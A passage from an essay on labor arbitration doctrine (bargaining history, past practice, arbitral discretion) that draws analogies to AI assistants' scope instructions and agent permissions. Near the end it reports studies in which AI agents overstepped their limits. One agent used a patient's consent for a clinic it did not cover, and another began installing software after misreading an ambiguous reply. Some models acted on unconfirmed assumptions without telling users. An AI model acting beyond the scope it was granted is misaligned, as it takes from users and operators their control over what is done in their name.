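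The textbooks defended strict use of the rule by pointing to the standard clause that forbids arbitrators to add to the agreement. Garrett replied that this clause does not make the document complete. The parties can make it complete, as the Postal Service and its unions did in 1971. They wrote that their agreement "correctly expresses all the rights and obligations of the parties" apart from a few subjects still under negotiation. In 1973 they replaced that article with one that kept in force the parts of the Postal Service's handbooks and manuals that dealt with pay, hours and working conditions. Garrett inferred that they had found it impossible to write down every rule for more than 700,000 employees in 35,000 places.

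Garrett argued that if arbitrators could not look beyond the document, they could not recognize a special meaning that came from the negotiations, work out what "just cause" requires in practice, or choose a remedy when the agreement provides none. Yet employers and unions expect them to do all three.

Garrett admitted that the Postal Service was an extreme example, and a small employer might well write down most of what matters. But whatever the employer's size, a clause about the arbitrator's powers is poor evidence that the parties meant to cancel everything they had told each other. A more serious difficulty is that an arbitrator hired for a single case knows only what the two sides choose to present, while Garrett knew U.S. Steel and its union well. Garrett acknowledged that such an arbitrator may have no solid way to learn a workplace's unwritten rules.

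### When there was no shared intent

Sometimes the evidence shows only that the parties never thought about the question. Goldberg (2013), in *United States Postal Service and American Postal Workers Union, AFL-CIO*, had to decide such a case. The agreement set hourly rates for non-career postal support employees. If the Postal Service could not recruit or keep enough of them, it "may pay higher hourly rates, with the concurrence of the Union."

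In November 2011 a Postal Service manager brought 117 requests for higher rates to a meeting with the union's president. The president refused to discuss them unless the Postal Service gave motor vehicle employees better duty assignments, which was a separate matter. The Postal Service then began paying higher rates without the union's consent. It argued that the union could object only to the amount of an increase. The union argued that it could refuse for any reason and demand anything in return.

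Goldberg started with the text, which favored the union because it didn't limit the union's reasons. The only witness to the negotiations was the union official who had written the sentence, which the Postal Service had accepted unchanged. The union had worried that low rates would leave jobs empty and tempt the Postal Service to hire contractors. It had also worried that high rates would make contractors look cheap, or discourage support employees from moving into career jobs that paid less at first. Both sides had probably expected to talk mostly about rates, but Goldberg found no evidence that they had discussed, or even considered, whether the union could raise anything else.

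Goldberg then asked what each side could plausibly have accepted. The union had written the sentence for its own purposes, so it probably would not have promised to approve an increase that harmed its other goals. The Postal Service probably would not have let the union hold up a pay increase over something unrelated to pay. Even the official who wrote the sentence testified that the union could not be "totally arbitrary". Goldberg concluded that the union could insist only on matters reasonably related to the proposed increase, such as giving current employees the same raise. The parties had 30 days to agree on a remedy before either could return to arbitration.

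A literalist would have ruled for the union, since the sentence contains no such limit. Goldberg based the award on a guess about the bargain the parties would have made, not on an intention they had actually had. The guess was fairly safe, because the Postal Service's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the union could raise some related matters, and the union's own witness had accepted limits on its power. If the two sides had been further apart, it would have been much harder to tell a reconstructed bargain from the arbitrator's own preference. Whether arbitrators should fill such gaps at all is part of the dispute over their discretion.

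### "Day" and "account access"

Bargaining history could settle the meaning of "any work over eight hours in a day". If the previous agreement said "calendar day" and the union had persuaded the company to delete "calendar", the union would have a strong case. If the company's negotiator had said that a day runs from midnight to midnight and nobody had objected, the company would probably win. If the union had proposed "work day" and later withdrawn it, the company would have some support, but the arbitrator should ask why the union withdrew it. Industry usage might help, though Jacobs notes that a day starts at midnight in some industries but not in others.

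The premium's purpose is of limited help because the premium could have more than one. If it compensates people for long, tiring shifts, the employee who worked from 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. on Tuesday has a weak claim, having worked only eight hours. If it compensates them for disrupted schedules, the claim is stronger, because the early start cut the rest between shifts from 16 hours to 14. Without evidence of which purpose the parties had, the union would again lose on the burden of proof.

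The support assistant has no bargaining history for "Answer questions about billing, refunds and account access only." The operator wrote the line alone, so there are no offers, objections or silences to interpret. But the model can look for other evidence of what the operator intended. Another line in the prompt might direct technical questions to a specialist team, which would suggest that "only" is there to divide up the work. If customers store years of their own files in the product, retrieving them is a more natural part of account access than it would be for a video subscription. A tool that lets the model send customers an export link would be even stronger evidence that account access includes retrieving files.

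An earlier version of the prompt could be as useful as the old police agreement was in Missoula. Suppose the earlier version listed "data export" and the operator later removed the term. The operator may have wanted the model to stop answering questions about exports because the model had given wrong instructions. Or someone may have shortened the prompt after deciding that "account access" already covered exports. In Missoula the negotiators could explain the deletion, but the model usually cannot see earlier versions, let alone the complaint or internal discussion that led to a change.

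The model may therefore have to do something like what Goldberg did and look for an answer that fits the operator's likely purposes. It could tell the customer not to cancel until the export is finished and, if it knows, where to get instructions. That would suit both an operator who only wanted to rule out homework and one who had no reliable documentation on exports. It would also protect the data without the model having to guess how the export works.

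## Awards that rely on past practice

An arbitrator can also find out what a clause means by looking at what the parties did under it before they disagreed. Areheart did this in the Y-12 dispute over Friday pay, after finding no answer in the agreement's words.

Mittenthal saw a special advantage in evidence of past practice. When an arbitrator adopts the reading that the parties' own conduct has already given a clause, less of the result comes from the arbitrator, and the losing side is more likely to accept it. But it can be difficult to establish what the parties did, and also to decide whether they did it because they thought the agreement required it.

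### Three kinds of conduct

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have adopted for sales and other business transactions, defines three kinds of conduct that arbitrators often treat as one. *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (New York State Senate, 2014) defines a course of performance as repeated conduct under the contract in dispute. The other party must know about the conduct, have a chance to object, and either accept it or let it pass. For example, a dairy that promised "morning" deliveries establishes a course of performance if it arrives at eleven every Monday and the shop doesn't complain.

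In the Code's narrow sense, a course of dealing is conduct in earlier transactions between the same parties that fairly shows a common understanding. A usage of trade is a practice so regular in a place or trade that people there can expect others to follow it, even if the two parties have never dealt with each other.

Under the Code, courts must reconcile all this conduct with the contract's express terms if they reasonably can. If they can't, the express terms prevail, followed by course of performance, course of dealing and usage of trade, in that order. The drafters' notes, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, explain that the parties "know best what they have meant" and that their actions under the agreement are the best sign of that meaning.

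Past practice in a workplace most resembles course of performance, since it usually involves the same employer and union repeatedly applying the same clause. But a practice that began under an agreement that has since expired is strictly a course of dealing. A practice can also concern something the agreement does not mention, such as giving employees a turkey at Thanksgiving, which is hard to describe as performing the agreement.

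### From habit to practice

People in a workplace do many things the same way for years without thinking of them as rules. Mittenthal proposed several tests for deciding which of these habits count as practices.

A past practice must be clear and consistent, so people must respond in the same way whenever the same conditions arise. A supposed practice fails this test if they have departed from it as often as they have followed it. The practice must also be long-standing and repeated. One or two isolated instances are not enough, though Mittenthal thought no formula could fix the right number. Finally, the practice must be accepted, with employees and supervisors both knowing of the conduct and regarding it as the correct and customary way to handle the situation. An arbitrator may infer acceptance from long acquiescence, but not if employees have kept protesting.

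Repetition is an awkward test of past practice when the event in question is rare. Wood (1981), in *Burkart Randall, a Division of Textron, Inc. v. Lodge No. 1076*, reviewed an award about a factory in Cairo, Illinois. December 24 and 25 were both paid holidays there, and any holiday that fell on a Sunday moved to Monday. In 1978, December 24 was a Sunday, so both holidays fell on the same Monday. The company paid for both but ran a normal shift on Tuesday. The union wanted double time for Tuesday, arguing that a holiday meant a day off as well as a day's pay.

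The same thing had happened in 1972, when the company scheduled no work on the Tuesday and gave notice that this was "in observance of the holiday season." The arbitrator conceded that one instance could not normally establish a practice, but gave this one weight because the situation had arisen only once before. The company said it had closed in 1972 because orders were low. If so, the closure was poor evidence of how anyone read the holiday clause, despite the notice. The court sent the award back for clarification because another article excluded the parties' past understandings from the agreement. The arbitrator could rule for the union on the ground that the agreement promised leisure, but not solely because of the 1972 closure.

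### How far a practice reaches

Even a well-established practice is no broader than the circumstances that produced it. In Mittenthal's example, a way of assigning work developed on the afternoon and midnight shifts to meet the needs of night work, and the union could not automatically extend it to the day shift.

The relevant circumstances are often hard to identify. Suppose that employees in department X have always done certain extra work at overtime rates, but the work has only come up when the whole plant was on a 40-hour week. Then business falls off and the plant goes to 32 hours. When the extra work comes up again, the employer shares it with other departments so that as many people as possible can work 36 hours. The union says the practice was that department X always does this work. According to the employer, the practice only determined who gets overtime, so department X has no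 claim to the work at ordinary rates.

The history fits both descriptions because the work and the overtime had always come together. Mittenthal would ask why the practice existed. If its purpose was to keep the work in department X, and the 40-hour week was a coincidence, the union should win. Without evidence of that purpose, he would adopt the narrower description. This default is cautious because it commits the employer only to what it has already done, but it makes practice least useful when conditions change, which is when people are most likely to disagree.

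A practice also does not include its side effects. Suppose a plant has one crew of electricians for existing equipment and another for new installations, and always gives overtime to the crew already working on the job. Over the years, the two crews happen to receive about the same amount. The plant has a practice of letting crews finish their own jobs, but no practice of equalizing overtime, so a crew that gets less overtime one year cannot demand more.

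Mittenthal's last consideration is mutuality, or whether the practice rests on a joint understanding and not just one side's choice. Harry Shulman, who decided disputes between Ford and the United Automobile Workers, wrote in 1952 that some practices are only "present ways, not prescribed ways, of doing things." Management may have picked a convenient method without promising to keep it. Whether an arbitrator requires mutuality depends on what the practice is being used for in the case.

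### Proving what happened

Shulman also warned that it is hard to establish a practice from memory. The union's witnesses remember the times the work went their way, supervisors remember the other times, and both leave out important circumstances. An inquiry into practice therefore tends to end in a "bog of contradictions, fragments, doubts, and one-sided views."

Written records are better evidence than testimony, but in 1961 plants seldom kept records of schedules and work assignments for long. Mittenthal found that the party relying on a disputed practice often failed to prove it, and that an arbitrator who couldn't sort out the testimony would usually decide the case on some other ground. In most cases where arbitrators did find a practice, the two sides substantially agreed about what had happened. Y-12 fits this pattern, since the deciding evidence came from the unions' own witness.

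Records can also be hard to interpret. The Federal Labor Relations Authority's *United States Department of the Navy, Puget Sound Naval Shipyard* (2018) arose from a dispute in Bremerton, Washington, over an apprentice who was promoted late. The union said the shipyard's practice was to promote apprentices every six months if they had completed 900 hours of training and met the educational requirements. A witness who had run the program for 30 years said the same, and nobody contradicted the testimony. A shipyard exhibit showed promotions at six-month intervals 60 percent of the time, and the arbitrator treated that majority as further proof.

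A practice that people follow only 60 percent of the time would normally fail Mittenthal's test of consistency. But the claimed practice covered only apprentices who had met the requirements, so the overall percentage doesn't show whether it was consistent. If none of the other 40 percent had met the requirements, the practice was perfectly consistent, but if most had, there was hardly a practice at all.

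### Giving meaning to unclear and general words

Mittenthal identified four functions of past practice. It can clarify ambiguous words, give general words a specific meaning, modify words that seem clear, or create an obligation that is not in the agreement.

Clarifying ambiguous words is the least controversial use of past practice. Mittenthal called a developed practice the best evidence of what the words meant to the people who wrote them. That seems too strong. Alex Elson, a Chicago lawyer who replied to Mittenthal, pointed out that arbitrators rely on the conduct of foremen and shop stewards who may have played little or no part in the negotiations. John Hogan, an economist who also replied, added that practice can be as ambiguous as words. When it is, he thought, it is usually better to choose the most reasonable reading of the clause.

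Past practice also helps define general terms such as "just cause." If a company has always overlooked lateness of less than five minutes, it probably lacks just cause to discipline a few employees for it without warning. The company can start enforcing the rule once it has told all employees that it will.

Past leniency does not always protect the next employee. In *The Uses of the Past in Arbitration*, a 1955 address to the National Academy of Arbitrators, Aaron recalled a company that had fired an employee for stealing scrap. The union objected that three or four others had stolen more valuable property and received only suspensions. But those employees had served for many years and were close to retirement, so firing them would have meant a heavy loss, such as a pension. The company had fired thieves in other cases, and Aaron concluded that it had applied one principle throughout, with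 exceptions for hardship. An arbitrator who only counted the suspensions could easily have inferred the wrong rule.

### When practice conflicts with clear words

Aaron's best-known example concerns a clause that seems to leave no room for practice. Under the clause, when employees have about equal skill and physical capacity, "seniority shall govern in the following situations only: promotions, downgrading, layoffs, and transfers." For five years the employer has also assigned overtime by seniority without exception. Then it suddenly stops, and the union files a grievance. The agreement gives management the right to direct the workforce except where another clause limits that right, and it forbids the arbitrator to add to or modify its terms.

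A literalist would rule for the employer, since overtime is not on the list and "only" rules out anything else. Aaron thought the practice should control. The negotiators might have believed they had covered every situation, or listed only those they had already met. They might have copied the clause from another agreement, or an overzealous drafter might have added "only" at the last moment. In any of these cases, nobody had decided to exclude overtime. The parties' failure to change the clause at each annual reopening mattered little, because employers and unions often put up with inaccurate wording rather than risk a new negotiation over it.

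Aaron compared the case to a will in which a woman leaves $10,000 to "my cousin, Richard Norton." She has a cousin of that name whom she never knew, and another cousin, James, whom she liked to call Richard. Under the plain meaning rule the stranger gets the money, but courts have found ways to avoid that result. On the ban against modifying the agreement, Aaron argued that the arbitrator would only be recognizing a modification already made, either by both parties or by the employer with the union's tacit approval.

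This last step is the weakest. The union's silence shows that it was content with the practice, but the union is trying to bind the employer, which may have seen seniority as a convenient way to hand out overtime that week. Aaron partly allowed for this. If the employer had introduced the practice on its own, under its general right to manage, it could not drop the practice without warning, but trying to drop it would count as notice for the future.

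Mittenthal found much merit in Aaron's argument but narrowed it. In Mittenthal's view, practice should change clear words only if the evidence is strong enough to show that both sides in effect agreed to the change. Mittenthal imagined an agreement providing that "seniority shall not govern the assignment of overtime work," whose drafters had meant exactly that. Even if the employer later assigned overtime by seniority with the union's expressed approval, Mittenthal would let the employer stop, because the original intention had never been in doubt. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If an agreed change is what matters, the parties can agree to change a clear clause as easily as an unclear one. Mittenthal acknowledged that the idea of the agreement as a "living document" could lead to the opposite result.

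Hogan took the opposing view that clear words control and that a party does not lose a right by failing to use it. A company may choose not to use a right to keep good relations, and a union may let a violation go because arbitration is expensive. If arbitrators treated such restraint as giving up the right, both sides would have to enforce every clause strictly. This objection is serious because relying on practice can discourage the flexibility that produces good practices.

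The Commercial Code takes a middle position. Express terms prevail over conduct, but conduct can show that a party has waived a term. The drafters' comments favor treating doubtful conduct as a waiver where this keeps contracts flexible and avoids hardship, and the Code has rules for reinstating a waived right. Under these rules, the employer in Aaron's case could return to the written clause only after giving its employees notice, which is roughly Aaron's fallback position.

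Arbitrators have since moved toward Hogan. In *The Ever-Present Past*, Mittenthal (1994) reported that most would now let clear words prevail even over a practice that both sides had accepted. About 33 years earlier, Mittenthal had expected the practice to prevail. Mittenthal explained the change by saying that a legal model of arbitration had replaced an older one that treated arbitration as part of collective bargaining.

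### Obligations outside the agreement

The fourth function goes further, because the arbitrator has no clause to interpret. Arbitrators have ordered employers to continue paid lunch periods, time to wash up, free milk and cheap electricity for employees' homes, though the agreements did not mention them. The usual argument for these awards is that nobody can write down every rule of a workplace, so negotiators who leave a known practice alone can be assumed to expect it to continue. Employers reply that management keeps every right it has not bargained away.

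Shulman doubted that negotiators share any such expectation. Shulman guessed that in many companies, the parties would have failed to reach an agreement if one side had proposed continuing all existing practices or letting the employer change any of them. If so, they disagreed about past practice even though they said nothing about it. Shulman therefore asked whether the parties had agreed on the particular practice in dispute.

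Mittenthal preferred this test to two others that arbitrators had used. One enforced only "major" practices, and the other only practices concerning employee benefits, not management functions. Under either one, an arbitrator could decide the case first and choose the label afterward. But the parties have seldom discussed a practice, so an arbitrator usually has to infer their agreement from conduct. In 1994 Mittenthal supposed that arbitrators would infer it for a longstanding paid lunch but not for a day shift that had always started at 8 a.m., and would disagree about the Thanksgiving turkey. Arbitrators are therefore again distinguishing benefits from management functions, now as part of deciding what the parties agreed to.

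The arbitrator in the shipyard case held that the promotion practice had become part of the agreement's article on apprentices. The Federal Labor Relations Authority set the award aside by two votes to one. The majority held that arbitrators may use practice to interpret an ambiguous term but not to create a new one, and the article contained nothing about when apprentices qualified for promotion.

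Ernest DuBester's dissent in the same decision is much more generous to past practice, and is easy to mistake for the ruling. DuBester quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *Warrior & Gulf* that the practices of a workplace are "equally a part" of the agreement, and would enforce a longstanding practice that one party followed and the other did not challenge. Even Mittenthal, who was sympathetic to practice, had thought the Supreme Court's statement "unduly broad."

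Employers and unions have also reduced the need for awards based on past practice. Mittenthal noted that agreements had grown from 30 pages to 100, or from 50 to 200, as the parties wrote down what they used to leave to practice. Some added clauses to exclude practices they had not written down. One auto-parts maker and its union declared all unwritten practices "abolished, null and void."

### How a practice ends

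An employer generally cannot drop a practice that has become a separate obligation while the agreement is in force, but it can announce during the next negotiations that it will no longer follow it. The union then has to get the practice into the new agreement or lose it. Wood describes an earlier case, *Torrington*, in which a company had revoked its practice of giving employees paid time off to vote. The union asked for a clause restoring the benefit, then apparently dropped the demand. An arbitrator enforced the old practice anyway, and the courts set the award aside.

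An employer can't end a practice that clarifies an ambiguous clause just by announcing that it will stop. The practice has become part of what the clause means, and signing the same words again carries that meaning into the new agreement. The employer has to change the words or persuade the union to give up the practice.

Changed circumstances can end a practice sooner. Suppose crane operators who handle very hot materials have always had extra breaks, and the company then installs air-conditioning in one cab. That cab's operator no longer needs the breaks if they were for the heat, but still does if they were for the strain of concentrating on dangerous work. As in department X, the answer depends on the reason for the practice, which perhaps nobody recorded.

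The steel industry put this idea into its agreements. Under the "local working conditions" clause, the employer had to continue regular local practices that gave employees benefits beyond those in the agreement. It could change a practice if it had first changed the basis for that practice and the practice changed as a result. A company with five people on a machine could reduce the crew after installing equipment that substantially cut the work. It could not do so merely because it found that four people could manage, or that its original estimate had always been wrong. If it installed better equipment but did not reduce the crew promptly, the larger crew could become a new protected practice.

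The clause gave employees stability but also preserved some mistakes. It mattered enough to both sides to cause an industrywide strike. Still, Mittenthal observed that it had not spread to other industries and that steel managers had become expert at making the changes it required.

### When silence counts as acceptance

Most practices depend on somebody's failure to object, but silence is good evidence of acceptance only if a person who disagreed would probably have spoken. Suppose that people who accept a practice always stay silent. Silence then multiplies the odds of acceptance by ten if nine in ten of those who reject the practice would complain, but by only about 1.1 if one in ten would.

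The parties obviously have to know about a practice, and the Commercial Code requires both knowledge and a chance to object. It also matters who knew. Mittenthal thought that in a plant of 50 people, the managers and union officers who administer the agreement probably know of any practice. But in a plant of 5,000, a department can have a practice that even its own steward hasn't noticed, and department officials cannot bind the whole plant. Elson raised the same problem about foremen who had gone along with something that their superiors didn't know about.

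People who know of a practice may also have other reasons to say nothing. Elson listed unions that were weak in their early years and employees who were afraid to file grievances. Even strong negotiators may leave a practice alone because the other side would want a concession for changing it. An arbitrator who relies on silence should therefore ask what the silent party would have risked or given up by objecting.

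These requirements matter less when practice only clarifies an ambiguous clause. Mittenthal thought it was then often enough to show that the practice existed, without proving mutual agreement. This is reasonable if the alternative is guessing from the dictionary, since even weak evidence is better than that. It is much less reasonable if a party's silence is used to override clear words or create a new duty.

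### Early starts and unanswered questions

Past practice could easily resolve Mittenthal's overtime example. If the company had paid the premium for years whenever a supervisor called someone in early, the union would have strong evidence that "day" means a work day. If the company had never paid it and nobody had complained, the evidence would favor the employer, but only if early starts were common enough for employees to have noticed that the premium wasn't being paid.

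It is less clear how either history would apply to an employee who works twelve hours straight from 8 p.m. The practice covers that shift if it fixed the meaning of "day," but not if the company was only rewarding people for getting up early. Without evidence of the purpose, Mittenthal's preference for the narrower description would limit the practice to early starts.

The support assistant's instruction contains the same troublesome word as Aaron's clause, "only." Suppose the assistant has explained data exports several hundred times in six months and nobody has corrected it. Those answers show how the assistant read the instruction, not how the operator did, even though they look like a long and consistent practice. An assistant cannot extend its own authority by repeating a mistake. The customers' satisfaction doesn't change this, because only the operator can relax the limit it set.

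The operator's conduct could provide the missing evidence. Suppose the manager responsible for the assistant reads a sample of conversations every week, has corrected several answers about refunds, and has seen the answers about exports without correcting them. The manager has probably accepted the export answers. If staff read only the conversations that led to complaints, their silence shows at most that few customers complained about exports. A contractor who reads every conversation but has no say over the assistant's duties is like Elson's foremen.

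Even real acceptance would have limits. An operator who accepts the assistant telling customers where to find the export button has not agreed to let it run the export and email the file to an address the customer supplies. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that act on behalf of patients, a patient agreed that an agent could sign a consent form for the patient's primary care office. The agent later booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic and cited the same consent, which did not cover the clinic. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that consent without a clear scope can "propagate indefinitely" as an agent moves from one service to another.

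Anthropic's rules for its programming agent, Claude Code, give repetition very little weight. In the agent's automatic mode, a second model checks many actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a user's approval of a dangerous action that this model has blocked covers only that action, unless the user grants a standing approval. A limit such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it, even if the agent judges that the reason for it has passed. These rules resemble Hogan's position more than Aaron's. They lead to some extra interruptions for the user, but they prevent an agent from treating a few tolerated actions as general permission.

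Past conduct can still help an agent understand what a person means. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) reports that an agent had been recommending a piece of software to the researcher in charge. The researcher replied "continué," which they normally used to mean "keep talking," but the agent took it as approval and immediately began installing the software. The reply was ambiguous in context, but the researcher's earlier use of the word favored the harmless reading. The agent also left no time for an objection, so the researcher's silence could not be taken as agreement.

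*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this last problem by proposing that an agent may act on an unconfirmed assumption if it tells the user about the assumption while the action can still be undone. In one test, 13 models had a tool for reversing their actions, and a search showed them one matching record and reported that a second existed. Twelve of the models acted on the record they could see, and 11 of those told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted. If a user was never told about the second record, their silence doesn't mean they accepted the model's assumption.

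Even an express approval may show little knowledge of what was approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. The support assistant's operator could get better evidence from a short weekly list of questions the assistant answered that its instructions did not clearly cover. If the manager read "data exports, 40 answers" every Monday and changed nothing, the assistant would have something close to a past practice.

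## The dispute over how much discretion arbitrators should have

Some of these awards depended as much on the arbitrator's judgment as on the evidence. Goldberg, for example, had to guess what the Postal Service and its union would have agreed to if they had thought about the question. Arbitral discretion is an arbitrator's freedom to use judgment where the text does not settle the matter. Arbitrators, employers, unions and judges have argued since the 1940s about how much discretion arbitrators should have.

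### Taylor's chairman and Braden's judge

George Taylor, a professor of industry at the University of Pennsylvania, made the best-known argument for giving arbitrators broad discretion. General Motors and the United Automobile Workers chose him as their impartial arbitrator, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Hall of Honor Inductee* notes that people called him "the father of American arbitration."

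Taylor (1951), in *The Voluntary Arbitration of Labor Disputes*, started from the fact that arbitration had replaced the strike. Unions used to stop work over everyday disputes until the two sides found terms that both preferred to a longer stoppage. Taylor argued that after giving this up, both sides still wanted an answer they could accept. The agreement often could not supply one because it was "skeletal." The parties seldom needed an arbitrator when a clause clearly settled a problem, so the difficult cases were those in which the clause gave no real answer, and deciding them meant continuing the negotiation.

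Taylor therefore preferred an "impartial chairman," who would work with a representative of each side to find a solution both sides could accept. If that failed, the chairman would decide, but would try to get the losing side to accept the decision. An outsider who heard only the formal presentations might miss the real problem, because representatives often "argue to win the case rather than to solve the problem." Taylor did not want the chairman to add basic new terms, change a clear agreement or split the difference regardless of the merits. If both sides wanted an umpire who simply imposed a decision, they were entitled to one.

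J. Noble Braden of the American Arbitration Association saw arbitration as a substitute for a lawsuit. Mittenthal (1991), in *Whither Arbitration?*, describes how an arbitrator who shared this view would work. They would read the agreement as a contract and consider fairness or the parties' purposes only if the words were truly ambiguous. They would also be more likely to follow earlier awards and to refuse to mediate. An arbitrator who shared Taylor's view would treat the agreement more like a constitution and be more willing to find obligations it did not state.

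When Mittenthal became an arbitrator in 1954, he expected Taylor's view to prevail, but by 1991 he had concluded that Braden's had. Ford is his clearest example. Shulman, Ford's umpire from 1943 to 1955, guided inexperienced negotiators and sometimes withheld a decision that might do more harm than good. After Shulman died, the company and the union let the next umpire know they wanted only rulings he could reasonably draw from the words of the agreement. They had learned to solve their own problems, and a creative arbitrator was more likely to surprise them.

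Mittenthal bases his claim of a wider trend on his own reading of thousands of awards. Even if he is right, the parties' change of mind does not show that Taylor was wrong, because agreements became more detailed and had fewer gaps. The same employer and union could sensibly have wanted Taylor's help in the 1940s and Braden's restraint later.

### What silence means

An arbitrator cannot always avoid discretion by sticking to the text. In *Reason, Contract, and Law in Labor Relations*, Shulman (1955) imagined an agreement that does not mention whether employees must accept overtime. The company disciplines an employee for refusing it. If the employer has only the powers the agreement grants, the discipline is a breach, because the agreement does not grant the power to require overtime. If the employer keeps every power the agreement does not restrict, the discipline stands. It also stands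 if the arbitrator declines to rule because the agreement does not cover the subject, so declining to rule favors the employer.

Many employers argue, under the theory of reserved rights, that management ran the plant before the union arrived and so keeps every right that the agreement does not expressly take away. Many agreements include a management-rights clause, but supporters apply the theory even to those without one. The theory gives supervisors a clear rule and encourages unions to negotiate for the limits they want.

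Unions reply that an agreement has implications as well as express terms. They often make this argument when a company hires outside contractors, relying, as in the NCR case, on the clause that recognizes the union as the employees' representative. Shulman described a middle position in which the company may use contractors if it has a good enough business reason, but he pointed out that the agreement does not specify which reasons are good enough.

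Garrett took a position of this kind in 1951. U.S. Steel had brought contractors into a plant to wash windows and shovel slag, and the agreement did not mention contractors. The company claimed it could contract out any work in the plant, even running the blast furnaces. The union claimed nobody else could do work that had belonged to jobs covered by the local seniority agreements. Garrett held that by recognizing the union, the company had agreed not to reduce the group of jobs the union represented "arbitrarily or unreasonably." He then sent both grievances back to the parties, who settled them without apparent difficulty.

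Garrett also thought the reserved-rights theory started from the wrong baseline, because since 1935 federal law had required employers to bargain over working conditions once their employees had chosen a union. But an employer can have a duty to bargain about contractors without having promised to limit their use. The parties may never have agreed to the reserved-rights theory either. Shulman thought some would have refused to sign it if anyone had written it down, and he had the same doubt about past practice.

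In 1959, Harvard law professor Archibald Cox argued that a plant has too many people and too many problems for the written words to be the only source of rights. He said it also needs a "common law of the shop," the unwritten rules that give the text its context. Cox would assume that negotiators accepted those rules unless they plainly said otherwise. The side that wants a purely literal agreement would therefore have to say so, whereas reserved rights places that burden on the side that wants a limit.

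### "Add to, subtract from, or modify"

Agreements often forbid the arbitrator to "add to, subtract from, or modify" their terms. Ford's also barred the umpire from substituting his discretion for the company's where the agreement gave the company discretion.

On a strict reading of this clause, enforcing any unwritten obligation adds to the agreement. But so does deciding whether an employee's long service should reduce a penalty, if the agreement says only that discipline must be "for cause." Shulman thought that arbitrators in discipline cases were clearly creating rules more than interpreting them, and that the parties expected them to.

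Still, the clause has some force. Fuller argued in *Collective Bargaining and the Arbitrator* that it was closer to the truth to say that judges read contracts freely and arbitrators read them literally, the reverse of what people often say. Courts had ordered employers to pay promised bonuses even though the contract said that the promise created "no legal liability whatsoever." They could do this because their authority comes from the law, while an arbitrator's comes from the contract, which gives an arbitrator less standing to disregard its terms.

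Fuller accepted terms that the rest of an agreement implied. In a 1949 award involving a Coca-Cola bottler, the arbitrator allowed a grievance over a firing although the agreement did not cover firings in its grievance procedure. The arbitrator reasoned that the right to file grievances was worth little if a boss could fire anyone who began to complain. Arbitrators considered the award bold, but Fuller thought a judge would have found it routine. The no-modification clause makes most sense as a ban on replacing an answer the parties gave. It is much less useful when they gave none, because the arbitrator still has to decide.

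The parties can also control an arbitrator's discretion by how they write each clause. Shulman observed that unions insist on strict seniority for layoffs, even though an older employee with a family sometimes loses a job while a younger one without dependents keeps it. They want a rule that leaves no room for favoritism, and he thought they would adopt the same rule if they controlled layoffs themselves. In discipline they want someone to consider the individual's circumstances, so the agreement requires only "cause." An arbitrator who used the same amount of discretion under both clauses would ignore the parties' choice.

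### The Steelworkers Trilogy

In 1960 the Supreme Court decided three cases brought by the United Steelworkers, known as the Steelworkers Trilogy. Two concerned which disputes must go to arbitration. In *American Manufacturing*, the Court held that a judge must send a claim to arbitration if the claim on its face falls under the agreement, even if the judge thinks it is frivolous. In *Warrior & Gulf*, the case about maintenance contractors, it held that judges should resolve doubts about coverage in favor of arbitration.

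The third case, *Enterprise Wheel*, concerned what a court may do after the arbitrator has ruled. The arbitrator had ordered the company to reinstate some employees. The Court rejected the company's argument that he had no authority to order this once the agreement had expired. It said that an arbitrator may look to many sources for guidance but may not dispense "his own brand of industrial justice." A court must enforce an award as long as it "draws its essence from the collective bargaining agreement," even if the judge would have read the agreement differently.

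Kramer (1985) quotes the Court's two main reasons in *External Law and the Interpretive Process*. Arbitration would not settle disputes if courts had the final say, and deciding them requires knowing the customs of a particular factory or industry.

Fuller discusses a 1957 case that shows why such knowledge matters. A union claimed that General Electric had put four employees in too low a job classification. The agreement listed numbered labor grades and pay rates but did not describe the jobs. An appeals court decided that there was nothing to interpret and refused to order arbitration. But a grade number can acquire meaning through use, just as a job title can. Fuller did not think the judges were biased, but he compared their literalness to that of a spectator who asks why a baseball player is still in the game after the umpire has called him "out."

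In 1977, St. Antoine defended deference differently, describing the arbitrator as the parties' "contract reader." The employer and union have agreed to accept the arbitrator's reading, so it becomes part of their bargain, and a court that corrected it would give them something they had not agreed to. This argument holds even if the arbitrator has never seen the plant. It explains why a court should accept the reading, but not how the arbitrator should arrive at it. St. Antoine also writes that the parties' intent "lies at the very heart of our endeavors."

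Many critics thought the Court had confused the two questions. In *Warrior & Gulf*, the Court wrote that parties expect an arbitrator to consider, as far as the agreement permits, productivity, morale and whether a decision will raise tensions. Philip Marshall, himself an arbitrator, called it frightening that an award might depend on a guess about tensions. Francis O'Connell, a vice president of Olin Mathieson, said the Court had wrongly assumed that both sides wanted arbitration of Taylor's kind.

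Garrett replied that the Court was telling judges how far an arbitrator could legitimately go, not how far one should go in a given case. A referee whose calls nobody can appeal still has to follow the rules. He also imagined a case in which a production crew, whose pay depends on a crane's speed, complains that the crane operator is slow, and the company then demotes the operator as unsafe. The arbitrator has to consider productivity and tensions to find out whether safety was the real reason for the demotion. This example answers Marshall's worry only in part, because the tensions here are evidence of what happened, and Marshall was worried about arbitrators who treat them as a reason to rule one way.

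Later cases kept judicial review narrow. The rule that an arbitrator may not ignore a contract's plain language comes from *Misco* (1987), but in the same sentence the Supreme Court said that courts should not reject an award because the arbitrator misread the contract. In *Eastern Associated Coal* (2000), an arbitrator had reinstated a truck driver who had twice tested positive for marijuana. The Court treated the award as if the company and union had agreed to the reinstatement, much as St. Antoine had suggested, and found that public policy did not forbid such an agreement. In *Garvey* (2001), an appeals court had overridden an arbitrator's findings of fact and ordered him to rule for a baseball player. The Supreme Court reversed because even an arbitrator's "serious error" does not entitle a court to decide the dispute itself.

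### Interpreting and rewriting

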